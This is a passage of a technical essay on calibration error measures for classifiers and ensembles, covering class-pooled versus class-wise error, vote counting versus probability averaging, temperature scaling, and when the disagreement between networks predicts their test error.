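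An ensemble that is always certain and always wrong reaches the limit of 2 with any number of classes. Its top predictions have a gap of 1 and a weight of 1, so they contribute 1. The other K − 1 classes are each given a probability of 0, but one of them is the true class, so their gap is 1/(K − 1) and their weight is K − 1, which contributes another 1.

How bad a CACE value looks depends on the range it is judged against. Jiang and colleagues report a CACE of 1.07 for ten pretrained networks fine-tuned on photographs and tested on cartoons of the same seven classes. That is 15% of the way from 0 to 7, but 54% of the way from 0 to 2. Halving CACE gives a number between 0 and 1, which is easier to compare with ECE.

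The limit of 2 applies when the class probabilities add up to 1, which the outputs of separate yes-or-no classifiers for each class don't have to do. If ten such classifiers output 1 for every image and each image has one true class, nine of the ten outputs for each image are wrong and CACE is 9. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) suggests class-wise calibration for such predictions.

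### How errors cancel between classes

Suppose an ensemble for two classes produces only two different outputs, each on half the inputs:

| Inputs | Probability of class 0 | True frequency of class 0 | Probability of class 1 | True frequency of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second half | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Every probability is wrong by 0.1, so the static calibration error (SCE), which keeps the classes separate, is 0.1. Pooling combines the two entries of 0.7, whose true frequencies are 0.8 and 0.6, and the two entries of 0.3, whose true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.4. These frequencies average to 0.7 and 0.3, so CACE is zero. ECE is also zero, because the top prediction always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

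The error could matter in practice. If class 0 is a disease that doctors should treat when its probability is above 0.75, the first half of the patients need treatment, but a doctor who relied on the ensemble would treat nobody.

This example also contradicts a remark by Jiang and colleagues that class-wise and class-aggregated calibration are identical for two classes. The two notions differ when both a probability q for class 0 and its complement 1 − q occur, because pooling then combines the inputs given q with those given 1 − q. The remark appears in a proof that uses an ensemble whose probabilities for class 0 are 0.1 and 0.2. The complements, 0.9 and 0.8, never occur for class 0, so the two notions coincide there and the proof is unaffected.

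With two classes, class-aggregated calibration is the same as top-class calibration, apart from exact ties, because every pair with a predicted probability above 0.5 is a top prediction and every pair below 0.5 is the complement of one. If the bins are symmetric around 0.5, CACE is exactly twice ECE, so computing both adds no information.

Jiang and colleagues point out that with three or more classes, neither notion implies the other. For example, the clinic's classifier that swaps the probabilities of conditions B and C (0.07 and 0.03) has an ECE of zero, but its CACE is 0.08 if the two values fall in different bins.

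With the usual ten bins, however, both values fall in the lowest bin, where the mean probability and the fraction of true pairs are both 0.05. CACE is then zero, while SCE with the same ten bins is still 0.027. So pooling can hide errors at different probabilities as well as errors at the same probability. The risk is greatest in the lowest bin, which combines the small probabilities of nearly all classes.

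#### How much cancellation is there?

Kirsch and Gal prove that CACE can't exceed the sum of the class errors, which is K times SCE. The two are equal when, at each probability, all classes err in the same direction. Any difference between their population values arises because errors cancel between classes. In the two-class example, the class errors sum to 0.2 but cancel completely, so CACE is zero.

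Some papers report the sum directly. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (Chen, Lukasik and colleagues, 2023) reports sums of 0.35 to 0.45 for small image networks on CIFAR-10 with 20 bins. Dividing by the ten classes gives an SCE of 0.035 to 0.045. The CACE of these networks with the same bins could be anywhere from zero to those sums.

On a finite test set, noise widens the difference between the sum of the class errors and CACE. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has similar numbers of predictions in each class, noise makes the sum about √K times as large as CACE, or about three times for ten classes. A large difference alone is therefore weak evidence of cancellation. To see how large the difference becomes by chance, one can draw artificial labels from the ensemble's own probabilities, as Kull and colleagues did in their test of class-wise calibration.

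#### One badly calibrated class among many

Pooling can also hide a class's calibration error without any errors of opposite sign, because the class makes up a small part of each bin. Kumar and Sarawagi found such a case in machine translation. They gave six pretrained translation systems the correct preceding words and checked the probabilities for the next token. For several systems, they also drew separate reliability diagrams for the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a translation, for three other common tokens, and for the rest.

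The end-of-sequence token was much worse calibrated than the overall diagrams suggested, while the other tokens roughly followed the overall pattern. When one English-to-German system gave the end-of-sequence token a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, it was correct only 60% of the time. If that token made up 4% of the predictions in the bin, a gap of 0.3 would change the pooled result by only about 0.01.

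The error mattered because this token determines where a translation stops. Kumar and Sarawagi corrected the token separately, based on how much of the source sentence the system had already covered. Unlike CACE, their overall diagrams weight each prediction by its probability, but CACE would dilute a single token's error in the same way.

### Should the classes be pooled or kept apart?

Pooling is most justified when there are many classes and most are rare. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, Liu and colleagues found that 30% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared no more than ten times. For a token that never appears, every observed frequency is zero, so its class error is the average probability that the model gave it. A class-wise measure would count all of that probability as overconfidence, even if the token was rare and its probability correct.

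Liu and colleagues then varied the number of bins from 5 to 500 for two language models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. They report the standard deviation of each measure across these bin counts, as a percentage of its mean:

| Measure | 2 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Class-wise | 40.9% | 44.9% |
| Pooled | 7.6% | 8.4% |

The pooled measure was far more stable, so the choice of bins is less likely to determine its result. Stability does not prove accuracy, because a measure that hides the same errors at every bin count would also be stable. The pooled error also fell steadily during the training of another 7-billion-parameter model, Baichuan-2. Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence for the measure, but it shows only that the pooled error fell as the model improved.

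Jiang and colleagues compared pooled reliability diagrams with separate diagrams for five randomly chosen classes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The per-class curves varied much more, which they take as a sign that calibration within each class may not always be perfect. But the smaller samples per class would make the curves vary more even if every class were perfectly calibrated, so we cannot tell from the diagrams alone how much real error the pooling hid.

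The earlier example of ten classes with 20 pairs each near 0.45 shows what each approach can detect. The table gives the average absolute gap that noise and real errors would produce together, treating the pairs as independent:

| Real error | Average gap, classes separate | Average gap, classes pooled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| All ten classes too low by 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Five classes too low by 0.1, five too high by 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

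When all classes share an error, pooling makes it easy to see because the pooled gap more than triples. The gap computed with separate classes rises by only a third, which is about one and a half times its typical variation between test sets. When half the classes err in each direction, the pooled gap does not change, and the error is only weakly visible in the gap computed with separate classes. More test images would make the error clearer there, but would never make it visible in the pooled gap.

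Pooling is therefore useful for questions about general overconfidence, such as whether to apply temperature scaling, which treats all classes alike. The pooled error is a poor basis for decisions about a particular class.

Kumar and Sarawagi's diagrams suggest a compromise between the two approaches, keeping common or important classes separate and pooling the rest. A hospital could report calibration separately for each dangerous disease and pool the many rare, harmless conditions, whose separate estimates would be mostly noise. It would need to choose the groups before seeing the results, because with enough classes some will look badly calibrated by chance.

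## What changes when the classifier is an ensemble?

The formulas for ECE and CACE are the same for an ensemble as for any other classifier. But an ensemble's score depends on how many members vote, how their outputs are combined, and how widely the resulting confidences spread. Counting votes from only a few members tends to produce overconfidence, averaging probabilities produces underconfidence, and less extreme confidences make the estimate noisier. The score can therefore change even when each member's calibration stays the same.

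### Why a few votes look overconfident

With M voters, a vote share can take only M + 1 values. Five voters can produce 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Ten equal-width bins put each of these shares in its own bin and leave at least four bins empty, so using 100 bins gives the same calibration error. With 100 voters, each of the ten bins covers ten or eleven possible shares, and errors of opposite sign can cancel within a bin. Ten bins therefore test calibration less finely for a large ensemble than for a small one.

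Rounding can also put a share that falls on a bin edge in the wrong bin. A program that computes its edges as multiples of 0.1 stores the edge at 0.3 as 0.30000000000000004, slightly more than the value it stores for three votes out of ten. If each bin includes its lower edge, a share of 0.3 then lands in the same bin as 0.2. Binning by the number of votes, which is a whole number, avoids the problem.

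A more serious difficulty is that a few votes poorly estimate how a larger population of models would vote. Suppose a training procedure could produce a huge population of models, and on every input 70% of them vote for class 1 and 30% for class 2. Class 1 is the true class for 70% of inputs, so the population is perfectly calibrated and its CACE is 0. If we draw two models at random for each input, both vote for class 1 on 49% of inputs, both for class 2 on 9%, and they split on the other 42%.

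| Vote share | Weight | Fraction true | Gap | Contribution to CACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.362 | 0.362 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.638 | 0.362 | 0.21 |

The two-model ensemble has a class-aggregated calibration error (CACE) of 0.42. When both models vote for the same class, its vote share is 1, but that class is correct only 64% of the time. With one bin for each possible vote share, the same population gives a CACE of 0.84 for a single model, 0.22 for five models, 0.14 for ten and 0.07 for 100.

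For any two voters, CACE with separate bins is exactly twice the fraction of inputs on which both are wrong. A vote share of 1 can't be too low. When the voters disagree, at most one of the two classes with a share of 0.5 is the true one, so that share can't be too low either. True classes can therefore exceed the number predicted by the vote shares only at a share of 0, where both voters are wrong, and this surplus makes up half of CACE. In the example, both models are wrong on 21% of inputs. A pair's CACE improves whenever the models make fewer shared mistakes.

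#### What happened with 100, five and two networks

Jiang and colleagues calculated CACE for ensembles of different sizes, using 18-layer ResNets that they trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They varied the training data, the initial weights and the order of the examples:

| What differs between the networks | 100 networks | 5 networks | 2 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 0.044 | 0.206 | 0.424 |
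| Training data only | 0.049 | 0.224 | 0.441 |
| Initial weights only | 0.098 | 0.278 | 0.450 |
| Order of the examples only | 0.101 | 0.278 | 0.459 |

In the top row, the error is almost ten times as large for two networks as for 100. By the rule for pairs, 0.424 means both networks were wrong on about 21% of the test images. Small ensembles also obscure the differences between the rows. With 100 networks, the highest value is 2.3 times the lowest, but with two it is only 8% higher.

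A rough calculation shows how much of the CACE in the top row could come from the small number of votes alone. It assumes that the population of networks is perfectly calibrated, that the ten classes are interchangeable, and that vote shares vary between images according to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for random proportions. The Dirichlet assumption is plausible because Jiang and colleagues found that the closely related beta distribution fitted the errors of their ensembles well. We set the model's one free parameter so that a single network is wrong 33.6% of the time, as in the experiment. The model then predicts a CACE of 0.40 for two voters, 0.17 for five and at most 0.012 for 100. The small number of votes can explain most of the measured 0.424 and 0.206 but little of the 0.044, which must come mainly from real miscalibration and the limited test set.

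The same arithmetic applies when a language model answers a question several times and the share of matching answers serves as its confidence. Five answers allow only six values. Even if the model's long-run answer frequencies were perfectly calibrated, the shares from five answers would be too extreme. Asking the model for a numerical confidence rating instead also produces a coarse grid. The six main models that Dai and Wang tested used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible ratings. Collecting more answers does not make this grid finer, as it does for vote shares.

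### Why averaging calibrated members gives underconfidence

Suppose that two classes are equally common and an ensemble has two members. Each member uses a different clue, which indicates the true class 80% of the time, and the clues' errors are independent. Each member gives a probability of 0.8 to the class its clue indicates, so each is perfectly calibrated.

| | Share of inputs | Average probability | Vote share | True frequency |
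|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members agree | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Members disagree | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Both clues are right on 64% of inputs and both are wrong on 4%, so when the members agree, they are right 64/68 of the time, or 94%. The average still gives a confidence of 0.80, which is too low, and its ECE is 0.68 × 0.141 = 0.096. Vote counting gives a confidence of 1, which is too high, and its ECE is 0.040.

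Agreement between independent clues is extra evidence that averaging leaves out. If both members had relied on the same clue, they would always agree and 0.80 would be correct. No fixed formula can correct the average, because the right adjustment depends on how much the members' information overlaps.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two of them have positive weight. They proposed passing the average through an adjustable curve, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, to make it more extreme.

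A later equation gives a short proof for two classes and shows how large the effect is. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, define a score

DC(p) = E[(y − p)² − p(1 − p)],

where p is the probability of the positive class and y is 1 if that class occurs and 0 otherwise. The score compares the actual Brier loss with the loss that the classifier's own probabilities imply. It is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For members p₁, …, p_M with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the score of the average is

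DC(average) = Σᵢ wᵢ DC(pᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²].

If every member is calibrated, the first sum is zero. The second sum is positive if any two members with positive weight sometimes differ, so the average has a negative score and cannot be calibrated. In the example with two clues, the members differ by 0.6 on 32% of inputs, which gives a score of −0.058.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends this result to a broad family of scoring rules. For members whose confidence is right on average, it finds that the averaged forecast is underconfident by exactly twice the expected disagreement between members. However, for members of a given quality, more disagreement improves the averaged forecast's actual score. For numerical outcomes, averaging the members' quantiles instead of their probabilities gives better but still imperfect calibration.

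#### More members, more underconfidence

With M similar members of equal weight, the disagreement term is (1 − 1/M) times the mean squared difference between two members. Two members already produce half of the maximum effect and eight produce 88% of it. Rahaman and Thiery's measurements follow this pattern closely. They averaged the probabilities of ResNets trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images:

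| Number of networks | 1 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of the average | 0.073 | 0.124 | 0.134 | 0.139 |
| Brier score of the average | 0.464 | 0.440 | 0.435 | 0.432 |

The ECE rises by 0.051, 0.061 and 0.066, close to 0.07 × (1 − 1/M). Jiang and colleagues' errors fell as they added networks because they counted votes, whereas here the ECE almost doubles. The Brier score still improves because the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of calibration.

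Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, show why accuracy and underconfidence tend to rise together. The ensemble's confidence in its top prediction Ŷ is the average of what the members give to that class, and no member can give it more than its own largest probability:

(1/M) Σₘ p_Ŷ⁽ᵐ⁾(x) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ maxₖ pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(x).

The ensemble's average confidence therefore can't exceed that of its members. If the members' average confidence equals their accuracy, an ensemble that is more accurate than its members must be underconfident. Adding a third independent clue to the earlier example raises the ensemble's accuracy from 80% to 89.6% but leaves its average confidence at 70.4%, so the ECE doubles to 0.192.

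Wu and Gales also prove that if each member's average probability for every class equals the frequency of that class, the same is true of the ensemble. This condition amounts to using a single bin for each class. The ensemble with two clues satisfies it, since both averages are 0.5, but still has an ECE of 0.096.

### Why ensembles have a reputation for good calibration

Averaging lowers confidence, which helps if the members are overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, give this explanation for the success of averaging in forecasting, where individual forecasts are often too narrow. Rahaman and Thiery demonstrated both outcomes with the same ResNets, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images:

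| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Average of the uncorrected networks, then temperature-scaled | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

Averaging the uncorrected, overconfident networks reduced their ECE from 0.098 to 0.059. Averaging the scaled networks, which were well calibrated, raised it from 0.021 to 0.132, higher than the 0.098 of the uncorrected networks before averaging. Wu and Gales's inequality explains part of that increase. The scaled networks had an average confidence of at most 0.708 + 0.021 = 0.729, so an ensemble with 78.4% accuracy had to be underconfident by at least 0.055.

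Training methods that make single networks less confident can cause the same problem. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, so an image might be labelled 70% cat and 30% dog. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) applied mixup to Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested three kinds of ensemble: separately trained networks, networks that share most of their weights, and one network run repeatedly with random units switched off. Mixup made all three more accurate but worsened their ECE. The single mixup networks were already underconfident, and combining them made the predictions even less confident relative to their accuracy. Label smoothing, which moves part of each label's probability to the other classes, also raised ECE, especially when the smoothing was strong.

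Wen and colleagues' remedy applies mixup only to classes on which the model is currently overconfident. After every pass through the training data, they compared accuracy and confidence for each class on validation images. Easy classes such as cars and ships received mixup in fewer than 10% of the passes, and hard ones such as cats and dogs in more than 80%. For the ensemble with shared weights, this cut ECE to less than a fifth of its value with ordinary mixup, while lowering accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On ImageNet, ordinary mixup raised ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%, and the selective version lowered it to 1.5%.

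### Should temperature scaling come before or after averaging?

In the example with two clues, temperature scaling after averaging removes all of the error. Dividing logits by a temperature T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to 1. With T = 0.5, an average of (0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.94, 0.06), while (0.5, 0.5) stays the same. Both match the true frequencies. The average needs a temperature below 1, which makes probabilities more extreme, whereas the overconfident single networks in earlier sections need a temperature above 1.

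Rahaman and Thiery recommend this order, which they call "pool-then-calibrate". In their CIFAR-100 experiment, it gave an ECE of 0.034, compared with 0.132 when they scaled each network separately before averaging. But the order may matter less than what the temperature is fitted to. They also tried scaling all networks by one shared temperature before averaging, and chose the temperature that gave the best ensemble. This worked about as well as scaling afterwards. The shared temperature left the individual networks slightly overconfident, so averaging brought the ensemble close to calibration. In the two-clue example, the shared temperature would again be 0.5. Each member would output 0.94 despite being right only 80% of the time, but their average would be calibrated.

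Wu and Gales found little difference between the two orders on CIFAR-100. They report the following ECEs for ensembles:

| Network | Uncorrected | A temperature for each member, before averaging | One temperature, after averaging | Six temperatures, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| DenseNet-100 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
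| Wide ResNet | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.012 |

The last column uses a different temperature for each of six ranges of confidence. This helped two of the four ensembles, whose uncorrected error presumably varied with confidence. For DenseNet-121, no correction made a noticeable difference. None of the four values is far above the noise floor for 10,000 test images, which leaves little room for improvement.

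*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that scaling before averaging can also change the predicted class. Suppose three members give class 1 probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is 0.52, so the ensemble chooses class 1. With T = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.997, 0.155 and 0.155, the average falls to 0.44, and the ensemble chooses class 2. As the temperature approaches zero, each member's output becomes a one-hot vector and the average becomes a vote share. Lowering a shared temperature therefore moves an ensemble from averaging, which is underconfident, toward vote counting, which is overconfident, and the best temperature lies between the two.

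Temperature scaling can't correct vote shares in the same way. A share of 0 or 1 stays the same at any temperature, and in the example of two voters drawn from a calibrated population, all the error occurs at those two values. Adding a small positive constant to every class's vote count before computing the shares would keep every share between 0 and 1.

### How the spread of confidences affects the comparison

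Averaging the members' predictions moves many confidences away from 1, which raises the noise floor. With 15 bins and 10,000 images, the noise floor is about 0.003 for confidences near 0.99 and about 0.009 for confidences near 0.90.

Noise makes an ensemble's improvement over a single model look smaller than it is, as it does with the benefit of correcting a network's probabilities. Suppose a single network always has a confidence of 0.98 and is 92% accurate, while an ensemble always has a confidence of 0.94 and is 94% accurate. The real improvement in calibration error is 0.060, but with 15 equal-mass bins the measured improvement would average 0.053 with 10,000 images and only 0.038 with 1,000.

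Spreading the confidences can also reduce cancellation, because images that a single network puts in its top bin may fall into several bins with an ensemble. The ensemble's ECE can then be higher than the single network's even if its true calibration error is lower.

### Comparing ensembles after temperature scaling

Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues proposed a different comparison in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020). They give each method its own best temperature, then compare log-likelihood, which is the log-loss with its sign reversed. To avoid fitting and testing on the same images, they split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on one half, compute the log-likelihood on the other, and average over several splits.

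Temperature scaling takes little compute and can be applied to both single models and ensembles. Without it, a method can rank first only because its default temperature suits the dataset, and the ranking can change once all the methods are scaled. Ashukha and colleagues also object to ECE because its bias differs between models, as the example of confidences near 0.99 and 0.90 illustrates. The log-likelihood needs no bins and is a proper score. Many elaborate ensembling methods did no better on it than an ensemble of only a few independently trained networks.

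In Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 results, the ensemble's log-loss is 0.39 lower than that of the single networks before scaling (0.782 against 1.17) and 0.30 lower after both are scaled (0.770 against 1.07). A single network could therefore get about a quarter of the ensemble's original advantage by fitting one number, while the rest reflects better predictions.

Choosing the temperature by ECE can make the probabilities worse overall. When Wu and Gales did this for their DenseNet-100 ensemble, the ECE fell from 0.025 to 0.018, but the log-loss rose from 0.670 to 0.685. Fitting the temperature by log-loss on the same data would avoid such a rise, apart from any caused by differences between the validation and test images.

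However, the log-likelihood does not measure calibration separately. Averaging the individually scaled CIFAR-100 networks gives a much better log-loss than the single scaled networks have (0.859 against 1.07), but more than six times their ECE (0.132 against 0.021). The ensemble is better for someone who needs the most informative predictions, but a single network may be better for someone who will act whenever a stated probability passes a fixed threshold and can't rescale it first. Comparing models only after scaling also leaves out how over- or underconfident an ensemble would be if it were released without scaling.

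Log-likelihood is also unsuitable for raw vote shares. If the true class receives no votes on even one image, the log-loss is infinite, and temperature scaling can't change that. With Jiang and colleagues' pairs of networks, the true class would receive no votes on about a fifth of the test images.

A comparison after scaling applies only if users have enough labeled examples to fit the temperature. Rahaman and Thiery repeated their fit with 100 different validation sets of only 50 CIFAR-10 images each. The ECE after scaling averaged 0.033, compared with 0.139 for the unscaled ensemble, but had a standard deviation of 0.019. The fitted temperature must also suit the data on which people use the model. In one test on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, scaling reduced the ensemble's ECE from 0.151 to 0.017, but other changes in the data could require a different temperature.

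## Can the pooled error tell when disagreement predicts test error?

Jiang and colleagues introduced the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE) to explain why a classifier's test error can sometimes be estimated without labels, which are often the most expensive part of testing. They trained the same kind of network twice, ran both networks on unlabeled inputs, and counted how often they predicted different classes. This disagreement rate was close to the networks' test error.

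There is no obvious reason for disagreement to match test error. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of inputs may never disagree, if they make identical mistakes, or may disagree on as many as 20% of inputs, if their mistakes are all on different inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal found in 2020 that disagreement is close to test error for networks trained on separate datasets. Jiang and colleagues found that this remains roughly true for networks trained on the same data with different random seeds.

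They call the exact version the Generalization Disagreement Equality (GDE). If h and h′ are two models from independent runs of the same training procedure, it states that

E[P(h(X) ≠ h′(X))] = E[P(h(X) ≠ Y)],

where both expectations are over training runs. The equality concerns averages, so a single pair may deviate from it.

Networks trained on real labels disagree more often than they are wrong on many inputs, and less often on many others. Calibration can explain why these differences nearly cancel over the whole test set. Error and disagreement would also match over the test set if every input were either easy, so that all networks get it right, or hard, so that they all guess at random, but then the two would be equal on each input. Networks trained on random labels come close to the hard case. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that their predictions for a CIFAR-10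 test image are uniformly distributed over random initializations, which makes both error and disagreement 90%.

### The proof for two classes

On every input where a fraction q of the possible trained networks vote for class 0 and the rest vote for class 1, two networks drawn at random disagree with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

If the vote shares are calibrated, a fraction q of these inputs belong to class 0, and a random network is wrong on them with probability 1 − q. The other inputs belong to class 1, and a random network is wrong on them with probability q. The expected error is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), which equals the expected disagreement. At q = 0.9, both are 0.18. Since error and disagreement are equal at every q, they are also equal when averaged over all inputs.

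The proof works for any kind of model and any source of randomness in training. It requires only that the vote shares are calibrated on the inputs in question.

It also shows what happens without calibration. If the true frequency of class 0 is f instead of q, then

error − disagreement = (f − q)(1 − 2q).

At a vote share of 0.9 and a true frequency of 0.8, the error is 0.26 but the disagreement is still 0.18. Disagreement underestimates the error when the ensemble is overconfident and overestimates it when the ensemble is underconfident. Miscalibration at a share of 0.5 has no effect on the difference between disagreement and error.

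### How CACE limits the gap

For any number of classes, let S be the vote share of the true class and T the vote share of a class drawn at random from the votes, as in the earlier discussion of CACE. The expected test error is 1 − E[S] and the expected disagreement is 1 − E[T], so the gap between them is

|E[S] − E[T]| = |Σ_q q · (P(S = q) − P(T = q))|.

CACE is the sum of the absolute differences |P(S = q) − P(T = q)|. No vote share exceeds 1, so the gap cannot exceed CACE. Jiang and colleagues prove this bound.

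The true limit on the gap is CACE/2. The differences P(S = q) − P(T = q) add up to zero, so replacing q with q − ½ leaves the sum unchanged, and q − ½ is at most ½ in absolute value. Jiang and colleagues mention that a refined definition of CACE could tighten their bound by up to a factor of two, but they prefer the simpler definition. In the earlier example of ten networks voting on 1,000 images, the gap is 0.059 and CACE is 0.160, so the limit is 0.080.

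Binning weakens this result because errors of opposite sign can cancel within a bin. Suppose we replace each vote share with the center of its bin. With B equal-width bins, no share moves by more than 1/(2B), so the sum changes by at most CACE/(2B), where CACE is computed without bins.

That value is at most twice the expected test error. If a fraction f of the pairs at share q are true, then |f − q| ≤ f(1 − q) + q(1 − f), and each of the two terms on the right adds up to the expected test error over all pairs. The bound for a binned CACE is therefore

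gap ≤ ½ · (binned CACE) + (expected test error)/B.

With a single bin, CACE is always zero, and the bound only restricts disagreement to between zero and twice the test error. With ten bins, a test error of 0.34 adds 0.034 to the bound.

### How close are disagreement and error in practice?

Jiang and colleagues measured both for 18-layer ResNets trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The last column applies the bound above to their results for ensembles of 100 networks and ten bins:

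| What differs between the networks | Test error | Disagreement | Gap | CACE | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.012 | 0.044 | 0.055 |
| Training data only | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.059 |
| Initial weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.030 | 0.098 | 0.083 |
| Order of the examples only | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.033 | 0.101 | 0.084 |

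CACE ranks the four rows correctly, and both CACE and the gap are more than twice as large when the networks share their training data. But the bound is 2.5 to 4.6 times the actual gap, so it is a poor estimate of the gap's size.

The lower two rows, for networks trained on the same data, matter more in practice because giving the networks different data means splitting the training set in half. Networks trained on the same data repeat more of each other's mistakes, so their disagreement underestimates the error by about a tenth in these rows. On CIFAR-100, the test error was 0.68, the gap between disagreement and test error was about 0.09, and CACE was between 0.38 and 0.39.

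Disagreement also tracked test error when Jiang and colleagues varied the networks' width, learning rate, batch size and other settings. For networks that differed only in the order of the examples, R² (the share of variance explained by a linear fit) was 0.94. Part of that correlation came from the difference between networks trained with and without data augmentation, and within each group R² was only about 0.73.

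#### Why can a single pair be enough?

The disagreement of one pair of networks estimates test error well even though an ensemble of two is badly calibrated, with a CACE of 0.424 in the top row. Jiang and colleagues find this surprising, but the high CACE comes mainly from having only two votes. The theorem requires calibration of the vote shares over all networks that the training procedure could produce, and a random pair's disagreement is an unbiased estimate of the average disagreement in that population, however poorly the pair's own vote shares are calibrated.

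In the top row, the disagreement of individual pairs stays close to the average, with a standard deviation of only 0.015. Jiang and colleagues derive an upper limit for this variation. The limit depends on a constant κ such that no pair's disagreement exceeds κ times the sum of its two error rates. The averages in the top row imply that κ is at least 0.52. Even at that value, the limit on the standard deviation is almost 0.10, which is far too loose to explain why the pairs vary so little. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) offers a partial explanation. It finds that repeated training runs differ little in accuracy on the whole population of inputs, and proves that class-wise calibration predicts how much their accuracy varies on a finite test set.

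Using more pairs still helps. In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the average relative difference between disagreement and error was 11.2% with one pair and 3.4% with four.

Lower variation between runs does not always come with better calibration. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) compares 10,000 training runs and finds that averaging predictions over altered copies of each test image reduces the variation in accuracy between runs but worsens calibration as measured by CACE.

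### What happens when the data change?

PACS is a collection of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Jiang and colleagues trained five pairs of pretrained ResNets on each style and tested them on all four. These are some of the results:

| Training style → test style | Test error | Disagreement | Gap | CACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch → sketch | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.039 |
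| Art → sketch | 0.387 | 0.364 | 0.023 | 0.237 |
| Photo → art | 0.332 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 0.294 |
| Photo → cartoon | 0.672 | 0.210 | 0.462 | 1.073 |
| Photo → sketch | 0.718 | 0.250 | 0.468 | 0.851 |

The estimate worked fairly well for several changes of style but failed badly for networks trained on photos and tested on cartoons. Their disagreement predicted an accuracy of 79%, but the actual accuracy was 33%, because the networks mostly agreed on wrong answers. The very high CACE reflects this failure, but computing it requires the labels.

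The gap was slightly larger for sketches than for cartoons even though CACE was lower, so a higher CACE did not always mean a larger gap. For sketches, the gap exceeded half of CACE (0.425), but the excess was within the allowance for ten bins (0.072).

That allowance is too small for networks without pretraining. Those trained on photos and tested on sketches had a test error of 0.782 and a disagreement of 0.239, a gap of 0.544. Their CACE was 0.795, which gives a bound of only 0.476. (The paper's table swaps the gap and CACE columns in this row.) The bound always holds when the gap and CACE are computed from the same votes. The conflict probably arises because Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement within five pairs, each trained on the same 80% of the photos, but computed CACE from all ten networks together.

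### Why the equality can hold without calibration

The GDE requires only that S and T have the same mean, while class-aggregated calibration requires them to have the same distribution. A CACE of zero therefore guarantees the GDE, but the GDE can also hold when the CACE is large.

Jiang and colleagues prove that expected disagreement can equal expected test error even when the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE) is not zero. Their example is a two-class ensemble that gives class 0 a vote share of 0.1 on half the inputs and 0.2 on the other half, so the expected disagreement is 0.25. If class 0 is the true class for 25% of the first half and none of the second, the expected error is also 0.25, but CACE is 0.35. The ensemble is overconfident in class 1 on the first half and underconfident on the second, and the two effects on the error cancel.

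Chen and colleagues instead derive the equality from the bias and variance of the models' predictions. If each prediction is a one-hot vector, the expected disagreement equals the variance between training runs, and the expected test error equals half the mean squared error. The mean squared error is the sum of squared bias and variance, so expected disagreement equals expected test error whenever squared bias and variance are equal on average. This is a single condition, while calibration requires a condition to hold at every vote share.

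In the PACS results, networks trained on cartoons and tested on art may be a real case, with a gap of only 0.002 but a CACE of 0.112. Some of that CACE must come from having only ten voters, so it does not show how badly calibrated a larger population of networks would be.

### Kirsch and Gal's critique

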